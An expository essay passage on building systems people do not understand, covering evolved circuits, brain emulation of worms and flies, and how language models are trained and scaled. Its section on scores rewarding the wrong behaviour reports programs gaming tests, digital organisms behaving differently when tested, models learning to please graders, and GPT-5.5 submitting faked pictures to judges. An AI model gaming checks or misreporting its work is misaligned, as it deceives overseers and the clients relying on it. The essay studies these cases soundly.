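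Although Thompson and Layzell did not know how the circuit measured time, their partial explanation let them learn something about its long-term behaviour that Thompson's tests could not have shown. Some circuits with feedback behave normally for a long time and then suddenly change, and a five-second test would almost never catch the change. Thompson and Layzell could argue that this circuit was very unlikely to change in this way, because its logic returns to the same state every time the input goes high.

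### Evolving on several chips at once

Thompson planned to fix the circuit's narrow tolerances by changing what evolution rewarded. He had already proposed in *Evolving Fault Tolerant Systems* that fault tolerance could be part of the task. In the 1996 paper, he planned to test every candidate on about ten FPGAs from different batches, each at a different temperature, with a range of supply voltages. A candidate would score well only if it worked on all of them. The chips could run at the same time, so evolution would take no longer. He later built equipment for this, which he called the Evolvatron. Thompson and Layzell (2000) continued the work in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*.

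Layzell considered two alternatives and thought neither was practical. An experimenter could restrict evolution to components that are insensitive to temperature, but the tone circuit had a narrow operating range even though the FPGA's cells had a wide commercial one. Or the experimenter could heat and cool a single chip during each test, but no chip can change temperature enough in a few seconds. He also worried that testing on several chips would prevent evolution from using physical effects that differ from chip to chip, some of which might be valuable.

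Two results gave good reason to expect the method to work. The original circuit tolerated a ten-degree range of temperatures because the chip's temperature had happened to drift over that range during evolution. Layzell also describes robot controllers that Nick Jakobi evolved in deliberately noisy simulations. Jakobi modelled only a few properties of the robot and its surroundings, which he chose by working out what a behaviour would need to carry over to the real world. His controllers for eight-legged walking and shape recognition performed very reliably in noisy conditions.

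None of this requires a mechanistic understanding of the evolved system. Jakobi had to analyse the robot's situation, and Thompson had to know that temperature and supply voltage affect transistors, which is basic electronics. Thompson didn't need to know how one chip differs from another, because testing on ten chips from different batches exposes the evolving circuits to those differences, including any that nobody has measured.

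An experiment can deliberately vary conditions such as temperature and voltage only if someone thinks of them first. Whitley and colleagues mention humidity and the proximity of FM radio stations as other conditions an evolved circuit might come to depend on. A condition that nobody thinks of may stay constant throughout evolution and then change when the circuit is in use. Thompson accepted that success was uncertain because he could not expose the circuits to every combination of conditions. He hoped instead to make it easier for evolution to find a general solution than a specialised one.

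Engineers can also wait for a failure and evolve a replacement. The magazine Tech Briefs describes a logic gate that evolved at 27°C and gave a growing false response as the temperature rose to 180°C. The experimenters then evolved a new gate at 180°C. They proposed the method for spacecraft, which may operate where nobody can repair them. The method requires no understanding of either gate, but something has to detect the fault before it does serious damage.

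### Scores that reward the wrong behaviour

Testing on more chips does not help if the score is wrong. In *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), circuits selected for a particular frequency oscillated at a multiple of it. The two frequencies looked the same in the measurements, much as a fast wheel can appear to turn slowly on film. Whitley and colleagues scored their oscillator by counting its pulses over one second, and the winning circuit produced roughly the right number, but at irregular intervals.

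Lehman and colleagues collected many such cases from the people who ran the experiments. One concerns GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolution and scores each candidate by how many tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. In another GenProg experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched files of correct answers. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave every candidate perfect marks. In both cases the experimenters looked at what the programs did, corrected the tests or banned the behaviour, and eventually got working repairs.

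Charles Ofria had more trouble with a population of digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves. He wanted to study how they evolved to withstand mutations, so he had to keep them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the system, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and removed it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received them. They passed the test and copied themselves quickly everywhere else. Developers of large language models have since had a similar problem with models that learn to produce what a grader rewards.

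Like Thompson, Ofria then varied the test conditions, giving the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but the organisms' speeds kept rising. They now performed, only some of the time and at random, the tasks that made them faster. An organism that did so half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and about half of its copies could then speed up in the main environment. Varying the conditions had worked against circuits that depended on a constant temperature, but it could not reliably catch an organism whose behaviour varied by chance.

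Ofria finally succeeded when he stopped relying on a separate test. He tracked how fast each line of organisms copied itself in the main environment and removed any organism that outpaced its ancestors. Because he now measured speed in the same environment where it was an advantage, an organism could no longer pass by copying slowly in one place and quickly in another.

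## Copying nervous systems neuron by neuron

A builder could skip evolution's search for a working design by copying one that already exists, such as a brain. If the copy has the same parts, connected in the same way, and each part responds to its inputs as the original did, the copy should behave like the original, even if nobody can explain how it works. Researchers call this plan whole-brain emulation, and Yudkowsky conceded in 2008 that it would eventually work.

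The difficulty is making each part respond as the original did. No copy will reproduce every molecule of a neuron, so the builder has to decide what to leave out. Physicists have a theory of which molecular details they can ignore when simulating fluids, but neuroscientists have none for neurons. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) describe the question of which biological details a faithful copy needs as central and unresolved. The candidates include hormones, individual proteins and the brain's many cells that are not neurons.

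They also distinguish a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which produces those outputs through the same internal causes at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the diarist well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up, because it learned from the diary and not from the diarist's brain. This distinction matters for control because people who expect a copy to act like the original in a new situation are relying on its causes being the same, and good imitation in familiar situations is weak evidence of that.

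### A worm with 302 neurons

The roundworm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. White and colleagues published a map of their connections in 1986, after 15 years of work. Their computer, which had 64 kilobytes of memory, was inadequate, so they traced the neurons through printed microscope images with coloured pens. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that affects another, and about 600 gap junctions, which carry electric current directly between cells. The map combines images of several worms. Later work found that up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

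A map like this shows where neurons connect, but not how strongly one affects another, and it doesn't reliably show whether the effect is to excite or inhibit. It also leaves out how each cell turns its inputs into an output. Many neurons in other animals send all-or-nothing pulses called spikes, but only a few worm neurons seem to do so, and the rest use smoothly varying voltages. Signals can also travel outside the mapped connections, because the worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that can act on neurons with no direct connection to the cell that released them.

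In 2023 Randi and colleagues measured how signals travel in the worm's head. They used light to activate neurons one at a time while recording the others, and covered 23,433 pairs of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the signals often took different routes from those expected from the wiring, because of signalling outside the synapses. This is a problem for the simplest version of the copying plan, because biologists had the whole wiring diagram and it was still a poor guide to what the neurons did.

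OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, set out to simulate an entire worm, from the pores in its cell membranes to its muscles. Its developers had electrical measurements for only a few kinds of pore and had to infer the rest from other species. Their simulated worm can crawl, but signals run only from its neurons to its body, so it cannot sense the results of its own movements. It also does not yet learn or steer towards food.

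BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, closed that loop. It has 136 detailed neurons and a body with 96 muscles, and it zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real worm does. The developers checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings and assigned properties to the others by grouping them with those five. They had a computer adjust the strengths of the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from living worms, rather than taking the strengths from the map. The model leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons, and no worm simulation yet includes neuropeptides.

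So after almost forty years with the map, nobody has built a working copy of the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues attribute this largely to immature recording tools and to laboratories that each collected part of the data. The delay counts against the idea that copying the connections is enough, but if they are right, it isn't evidence against copying in principle.

### The fruit fly as a network of identical neurons

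The fruit fly has a much bigger brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Dorkenwald and colleagues published a complete wiring map of one female fly's brain in 2024, after software traced the neurons and people spent about 33 person-years correcting the results. Flies are useful for testing a copy because geneticists can switch on or silence a single type of neuron in a living fly and see what the fly does.

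Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned this map into a model of 127,400 neurons. They copied which neurons connect and by how many synapses. To decide whether a neuron excites or inhibits others, they used a program's predictions, based on microscope images, of the chemical it releases. They then gave every neuron the same simple behaviour. If $v$ is a neuron's voltage and $g$ is its recent input,

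$$\tau_m \frac{dv}{dt} = g - (v - v_{\text{rest}}), \qquad \tau_s \frac{dg}{dt} = -g.$$

The voltage drifts back to a resting level of −52 millivolts over about $\tau_m$ = 20 milliseconds, and inputs fade over about $\tau_s$ = 5 milliseconds. A neuron that reaches −45 millivolts spikes and resets. Each spike changes $g$ in the neurons it reaches by 0.275 millivolts per synapse, up or down. With these numbers, one spike can make a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through about 160 or more synapses, so most neurons need many spikes close together.

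The researchers took every value from earlier work except the synapse strength, 0.275, which they set using a response that biologists already understood well. When a fly tastes sugar, a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. The researchers adjusted the synapse strength until moderate activity in the sugar-sensing neurons drove MN9 at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

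They then tested the model on neurons they had not used to set it. For each of 106 types of neuron in the fly's feeding region, they simulated switching on that type alone to see whether MN9 would fire, then used light to switch on the same type in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make MN9 fire, and 10 of them did make flies extend the proboscis. Of the other 95 types, four made at least some flies do so. The predictions were 95 per cent correct, but answering "no" every time would have scored 87 per cent, because most types have no effect. It is much more impressive that the model found 10 of the 14 effective types with only one false positive.

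Of the 164 predictions the researchers could test, 91 per cent agreed with experiment, or 84 per cent without that screen. The details of the wiring mattered. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, sugar activated MN9 in only one of 100 simulations, compared with all 100 in the original model.

One of the model's successes is especially relevant to Hillis's argument because copying the connections between neurons led to correct predictions before the researchers had an explanation. Earlier work suggested that a group of taste neurons, labelled Ir94e, attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. The researchers had not known how these neurons affected feeding. In the model, the neurons suppressed feeding, but not strongly enough to stop a response to very sweet food. Experiments on flies confirmed both predictions.

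The model's failures also had identifiable causes. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. The model therefore missed the role of a cell type called Phantom, which seems to promote feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. It was also wrong about a cell type called Usnea, which a genetic experiment suggested relies on neuropeptides, and the model leaves those out. Shiu and colleagues could diagnose these errors because they knew what they had omitted and could check the model against living flies.

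### Training the values nobody had measured

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues dealt with the missing values differently. They studied the part of the fly's brain that detects visual motion. It repeats nearly the same small circuit across the field of view, so they assembled one circuit from partial maps and tiled it 721 times, which produced a network of 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections.

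The researchers assumed that neurons of the same type behave alike and that a connection's strength is proportional to its number of synapses. This left 734 unknown numbers: how quickly each type responds, its resting voltage, and how strong one synapse is between each pair of types. They then trained the network to estimate motion in clips from *Sintel*, an animated film. Training adjusted only these numbers and a small second network that converted the neurons' activity into an estimate of motion. The second network received activity from only one instant at a time, so it could not detect motion by itself.

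The researchers trained the model without any recordings of neural activity, so they could use recordings to test it. They trained 50 versions and compared the ten best with the results of 26 earlier studies. Some visual neurons respond more strongly when light increases and others when it decreases. The median prediction of the ten versions was right for all 32 cell types whose preference biologists had established. The model also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 neurons detect motion in particular directions.

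The network needed both the full wiring and the training. With the full wiring but random values for the unknown numbers, it still got the light preferences right but predicted responses to direction poorly. A network trained with only a rough plan of which cell types connect predicted neural activity poorly.

But training did not always find the fly's own solution. In the fly, one kind of T4 neuron responds to upward motion. The 50 trained networks fell into three groups, in which this neuron preferred upward motion, preferred downward motion, or had no preference. The groups' average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so performance barely distinguished the correct preference from the opposite one. A recording from this one neuron was enough to identify the correct group, which also settled the behaviour of two types of neuron that feed into it. Copying the fly therefore required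 the recording, although any of the better networks would have worked as a motion detector.

### Brains in simulated bodies

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems, where Shiu now works, showed a simulated fly that walked and groomed itself under the control of a copied brain. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) called the fruit fly "the first animal with a working digital brain" and said its behaviour was 91 per cent accurate. That figure appears to come from Shiu and colleagues, who had reported it for predictions about a brain with no body. The copied brain cannot change its connections, so the fly cannot form memories.

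It is also doubtful how much of the walking came from the copied brain. The body was NeuroMechFly, an existing physics model with its own walking controllers. According to *The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026), the copied brain drove this body through a few descending neurons that the company had selected by hand. Descending neurons carry commands from the brain to the body. The map Eon used covers the brain but not the nerve cord, which contains the circuits that move a real fly's legs.

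A second wave of demonstrations followed the release of a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, which has more than 166,000 neurons. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported that software engineers had used the map to play *Doom* and *Super Mario 64*. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the source code of such projects, found that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement, and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. The developer of a project in which a fly played the rhythm game *Beat Saber* said that it was overtrained on a single track and failed on others.

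An experiment from the University of Washington shows why realistic movement is poor evidence that a nervous system has been copied correctly. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring of a worm's nervous system to the body of a fly. They trained an artificial network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's six legs, and the creature walked very much like a fly. The researchers call the result biologically meaningless, because the trained network could produce good walking from the wrong animal's nervous system. Although the experiment failed as a copy, it succeeded as a way to build a walking machine, which counts in favour of the construction claim.

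Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, avoided this problem by not training their network. They simulated a female fly's brain and nerve cord from a map of its neural connections, leaving Shiu's values unchanged. Seven of 15 pathways with known functions passed tests the researchers had written in advance. In a simulated body, the fly reached 95 per cent of the odour sources in a set of arenas. When they rewired the network at random but kept each neuron's number of connections, the fly reached 18 per cent.

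A rule that the researchers wrote by hand steered the fly, so these numbers don't show that the copied brain could find its way around. The rule compared the odour on the fly's left and right and turned the fly. The brain supplied one number, which set whether the fly was attracted or repelled and how strongly. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the wiring computes the turn. When Muñoz Arias rebuilt the system and switched off the rule, the fly did no better than a random walk. When he kept the rule and fixed the number at a positive value, a fly with shuffled wiring found as many sources as the original, and so did one without the brain region that normally supplies the number. His rebuilt fly scored lower than the published one to begin with (about 71 per cent), but that would not easily explain these results.

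Muñoz Arias also ran the female and male maps in simulated bodies of his own, without such help. Sugar on the mouthparts made the proboscis extend every time, and pushing a leg joint made the leg resist. But neither fly could stand, walk on six legs or stay upright in the air. He suggests three reasons: the number of synapses is only a rough guide to the strength of a connection, the maps omit chemical signals and most gap junctions, and the simulated body may move differently from a real one. By late 2026, researchers had shown that copied wiring can produce reflexes and commands, but they had not produced a copied fly that could coordinate its own body.

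### Which details a copy has to keep

Experimenters can test which details a model needs by removing them one at a time. When Muñoz Arias randomly reassigned connections among neurons of the same type, sugar still activated MN9 at close to the normal rate or above it. When he kept every connection but shuffled the numbers of synapses, MN9 went silent or nearly so. Feeding therefore depends on the types of neuron and the numbers of synapses, but not on which neuron of a type connects to which. The leg's resistance to a push depended on more detail, and usually weakened even when he swapped partners within a type. Lappalainen and colleagues found that they could treat the four kinds of T4 neuron as one type, and likewise the four kinds of T5, without harming their model's predictions. Treating all excitatory neurons as one type and all inhibitory neurons as another made the predictions about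 as poor as those of an untrained network.

There may be no single level of detail that is right for copying a whole brain. A copy that is detailed enough to reproduce feeding can be too crude to reproduce walking, and its builder would not discover this by testing only feeding.

Removing details from a model also cannot show the importance of something the model never included. In a real fly, a large neuron called the giant fibre triggers an escape jump, partly through gap junctions that are missing from the wiring map. In Minnick's model, the giant fibre fired but the jump neuron did not. The researchers could repair the pathway by adding a connection by hand because other biologists had already found the gap junctions in living flies.

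Their model of smell had a fault that was harder to see. In a fly, 5 to 10 per cent of the neurons that store odour memories respond to a given smell. In the model, 68 per cent responded, whatever the smell, and they stayed active after it was gone. The simulated fly avoided an odour after the researchers paired it with a punishment signal, but it also did so after punishment with no odour present, so it had not learned to associate the two. When the researchers reduced the output of one class of neuron to 15 per cent of its original strength, the responses came close to the real range and the simulated fly learned only from the pairing. They knew from recordings of real flies which neurons to suspect and how far to reduce their output.

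Copying a nervous system therefore requires understanding its parts rather than how they produce behavior. Shiu and colleagues could model a fly's feeding without knowing how it decides to eat, but they needed to know how neurons add up their inputs, which chemicals excite or inhibit them, and which cells detect sugar. If the wiring and the task are known, training can supply many of the missing values, though it may produce a mechanism that the animal does not use. A copy also gives its builder less control than the argument for copying suggests, because knowing the original helps to predict the copy only where the copy is faithful, and the builder has to find out where that is.

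Copying a human brain this way would be very difficult. Researchers have mapped about a cubic millimetre of human cortex, less than a millionth of the brain, and have fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in that sample. Mapping requires slicing the brain, so researchers would have to record its activity first to have anything to compare with the copy. Nobody has yet recorded 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. Even in the worm C. elegans, which has only 302 neurons, the best recordings cover about half.

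## Large language models produced by training

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers fill a neural network with random numbers and have a computer adjust them gradually until the network predicts human writing well, rather than copying a brain or waiting for random mutations. These models can hold a conversation, write software and prove theorems, so they are a test of the construction claim on abilities much closer to general intelligence than sorting sixteen numbers or lifting a fly's proboscis.

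### Predicting the next piece of text

A program first cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Nearly all language models then pass these lists through a transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. In each layer, every token's list takes in a weighted mixture of the lists for earlier tokens and then goes through some more multiplication and addition. The last layer produces a score $z_i$ for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

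$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The model's parameters are the multipliers in this arithmetic, and training adjusts them. Developers judge the predictions by their loss, the average of $-\ln p$ over a text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

Suppose a text continues "The cat sat on the" with "mat", and the model gives "mat" a probability of 25 per cent, "sofa" 50 per cent and "moon" 25 per cent. The loss on that token is $-\ln 0.25$, or 1.39. The loss changes with each token's score at a rate of $p_i$, the token's probability, for a wrong token and $p_i - 1$ for the right one. Moving each score by that amount in the opposite direction raises the score for "mat" by 0.75 and lowers "sofa" by 0.5 and "moon" by 0.25. The probability of "mat" rises to 52 per cent, and the loss falls to 0.66.

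In a real network the scores depend on billions of parameters, and training can change only those. A procedure called backpropagation works backwards through the layers to find how a tiny change in each parameter $\theta$ would change the loss $L$. The computer then updates every parameter at once:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta},$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. Each update averages over a batch of text, often millions of tokens, and developers repeat it until the model has gone through trillions. They call this stage pretraining.

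Some text is hard to predict without abilities well beyond grammar. The token after "37 + 48 =", for example, is easy to predict for anyone who can add. A good predictor is also a good compressor, because a token with probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to store. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) writes that developers are mostly harnessing intelligence that comes from a "much simpler and less interpretable process", which is training a compressor. His description is close to what Hillis hoped for in 1988.

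Developers know every rule by which the parts of the network interact. In principle, a person could use these rules to calculate one token of a 70-billion-parameter model's answer by hand, in roughly 140 billion arithmetic steps. They would probably still have no idea why the model produced that token.

### Feedback and graded tasks

A model fresh from pretraining continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions, as an exam paper would. Developers first train it on examples of good answers, with the same loss as before. Then they use people's preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score $r$ such that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

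$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

If one answer scores a point higher than another, raters should prefer it about 73 per cent of the time. The language model then produces answers of its own, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring ones more likely. In 2022 OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but lacked this training.

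For mathematics and programming, developers can replace the raters with an automatic check. If a model tries a problem sixteen times and gets it right four times, its average score is 0.25. Each right answer beat the average by 0.75, so training raises the probability of every token in it. The wrong answers fell short by 0.25, so training makes their tokens less likely. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported using little more than this, with some points for layout, on a model called R1-Zero. Its score on a set of hard competition problems rose from 15.6 per cent to 71.0 per cent. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to go back and check its own working, although nobody had programmed it to do so. (It had presumably met people checking their working in its pretraining text.)

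| Stage | What developers choose | What training settles |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The text, the network's size and layout, the loss, the step size | The value of every parameter |
| Human feedback | The raters and their instructions | Which features of an answer raise its reward |
| Graded tasks | The problems, the tools and the grader | The methods by which the model solves them |

The right-hand column lists most of what people would normally call the design of a mind. Developers influence these items only through those in the middle column, and sometimes get behaviour they did not want.

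### What a scaling law predicts

Training a large model is expensive, and developers want to know in advance how good it will be. They can predict its loss quite well without understanding the model, by training many small ones and extending the trend. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind did this with more than 400 models and fitted the formula

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}.$$

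$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite text, because people's writing is not completely predictable. The other two terms are the additional loss from having a finite model and finite data.

Their values are now history, but they show how developers use such a law. Hoffmann and colleagues found $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.28$. DeepMind already had a model called Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Training takes about $6ND$ operations, so for a similar cost DeepMind could train a model a quarter of the size on 1.4 trillion tokens. For that model, named Chinchilla, the formula gives

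$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.28}} = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94.$$

A loss of 1.94 means the model is on average about as uncertain as someone choosing among seven equally likely tokens. The same formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher. Chinchilla did perform better, scoring more than seven percentage points higher than Gopher on a broad exam of school and professional subjects. Two years earlier, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most extra computing power to train bigger models, and much of the field had followed that advice.

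The 2022 fit was faulty. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI recovered the data from one of DeepMind's graphs and fitted it again. They pointed out that margins of error as narrow as the published ones would have required more than 600,000 training runs. Their new values were $E = 1.82$, $A = 482$, $B = 2085$, $a = 0.35$ and $b = 0.37$.

| Model | Fit | Model-size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
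|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 2022 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Gopher | 2024 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 2024 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

The correction halves Chinchilla's predicted advantage but supports the decision to build it. With a fixed amount of computation, making the model 1 per cent bigger means using about 1 per cent less text, so the best balance comes when $a$ times the penalty for limited model size equals $b$ times the penalty for limited text. With the corrected values, these products are nearly equal for Chinchilla, at 0.028 and 0.027. With the 2022 values they are 0.028 and 0.046, so the best balance would have been a smaller model trained on more text.

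Developers later chose to train smaller models on more text than the Chinchilla balance suggests. That balance minimises the cost of training, but a popular model also costs money every time somebody uses it, and a smaller one is cheaper to run. Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that leading models now train on up to 100 times more text than the balance would suggest for their size.

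### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

The law predicts average loss, which can barely change when a model gains an ability that matters a great deal to people. Suppose one token in ten thousand is the answer to a sum. A model that raises the probability it gives each correct answer from 1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent has learned arithmetic, but its average loss falls by less than 0.0005.

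In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if it was absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a test of adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion to score higher, so size alone did not set the threshold.

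Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps came mostly from the scoring. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, it gets all ten tokens of an answer right with a probability of about $p^{10}$. As $p$ rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99, the chance of a perfect answer rises from 0.1 per cent to 11, 35 and 90 per cent. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct sums, its improvement looked smooth. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring methods. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only if the model ranked the right option first.

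Many of the jumps in measured ability do not reflect any sudden change in the model. But people who use a model for arithmetic need the whole answer to be right, so the sudden change in usefulness is real. A smooth measure helps with forecasting only if somebody chooses it beforehand and knows what value corresponds to a usable ability. OpenAI managed this in one case. In 2023 it reported that it had predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power, which it could do because it already knew which problems to measure.

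Nobody had a forecast of that kind for abilities in general. In November 2026 Pachocki published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's response that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Given the GPT-4 result, this is too strong if taken literally, but it is a fair criticism of the field's record. Developers learned most of what their models could do by building them and trying them out.

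In 2025 David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell questioned whether the abilities of large language models should be called emergent. They argued that emergence in physics involves a simpler description that can replace the detailed one, as density and velocity replace the positions of individual particles in a fluid. A surprising test score does not show that a language model has a simpler description of this kind. They also distinguished systems that get complex behaviour from simple interacting parts, such as snowflakes, from systems that take in complexity from a complicated environment, as language models largely do. This is awkward for anyone who hoped that intelligence would emerge from a big enough network, but less so for Hillis, who expected that his emergent system would have to get its knowledge from people.

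### Hillis's estimate in parameters

Hillis guessed that an intelligent machine would need to store a billion bits of acquired knowledge, give or take a factor of a hundred. He also remarked that one could measure the total without finding out where each fact was stored. Spreading information across a network, as a hologram spreads an image across a plate, does not increase the network's capacity.

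In 2025, John Morris and colleagues measured how much small transformers can memorise. They trained hundreds of them on random strings, which contain no patterns, so a model could predict them only by memorising them. A token drawn from 2,048 equally likely symbols carries 11 bits. If a model gives the correct token a probability of one half, one bit of uncertainty remains, so the model must have stored the other ten. The researchers added up the stored bits for larger and larger sets of strings and found that the total stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

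At that rate, Hillis's billion bits would fit in a model with about 280 million parameters. His full range, from 10 million to 100 billion bits, corresponds to models with 3 million to 28 billion parameters. Models with 280 million parameters write fluent sentences but reason poorly. Google's Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter model from 2025 that can converse in many languages and write working programs, is just under his upper limit. Chinchilla's capacity, about 250 billion bits, is two and a half times that limit.

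So Hillis's central figure looks too low for a language model, but his range holds up surprisingly well. The comparison is rough, because he was estimating what one person learns, and even a small language model has picked up facts from thousands of fields. He also left out inherited intelligence, the framework a person is born with that determines what they can learn, whereas a language model has to keep everything it gains from training in the same parameters. Tests with random strings also measure how much a model can hold, which may differ from how much it uses. In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured factual knowledge instead and found about 2 bits per parameter, which would raise the upper limit to 50 billion parameters.

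Hillis's guess that storage would be 10 per cent efficient was also reasonable. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, so a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter is an efficiency of 22 per cent.

The same measurement helps explain why training produces more than memory. At a loss of 1.94, Chinchilla fails to predict about 2.8 bits of each token in its training text, or about 3.9 trillion bits over 1.4 trillion tokens. That is more than fifteen times what the model could hold, so memorising individual passages can do little to lower its average loss, and the model has to learn patterns that recur across many texts.

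### What the models could do by late 2026

The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The score is the percentage of projects for which human judges think a reasonable client would accept the result. *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the projects took human professionals a median of 11.5 hours. The best system completed 2.5 per cent of them acceptably in October 2025 and 16.1 per cent by July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2.

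Judging the work was also difficult. 新智元 reports that when AI judges were tried in place of the index's human ones, they overrated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by a factor of nearly three. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, which a judge could discover only by opening the model. Mathematics is easier to check. Anthropic also reports that the new model took 30 hours to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can verify. People can be confident in the result without knowing how the model found each step, as Hillis could with his sorting networks.

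Ordinary office work has no such checker. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

A system that completes two-fifths of a varied set of professional projects and can formalise a famously difficult proof has a better claim to be called intelligent than anything Hillis had in mind when he wrote about whirlpools, though people can still dispute the label. The system's developers had no reductionist account of how it does either task. The construction claim was a reasonable hope in 1988, and language models have largely confirmed it.

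### How much of the advance came from insight

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed in 2008 about whether AI would come from a few deep insights or from a mass of accumulated detail. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in what models can do. Spending more on computers to train models, which at first seemed to be a third answer, has therefore contributed less. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, at about $2 \times 10^{25}$, so most of these much more capable models used less than five times as much computing power. Vladimir Nesov points out in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more,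 since the figure covers only "most" of them.

Much of the improvement came after pretraining. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with roughly equal losses that scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability. He credits much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the pace of progress nearly doubled in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before answering.

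Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss, measured on text from the company's own code, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the acceleration is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

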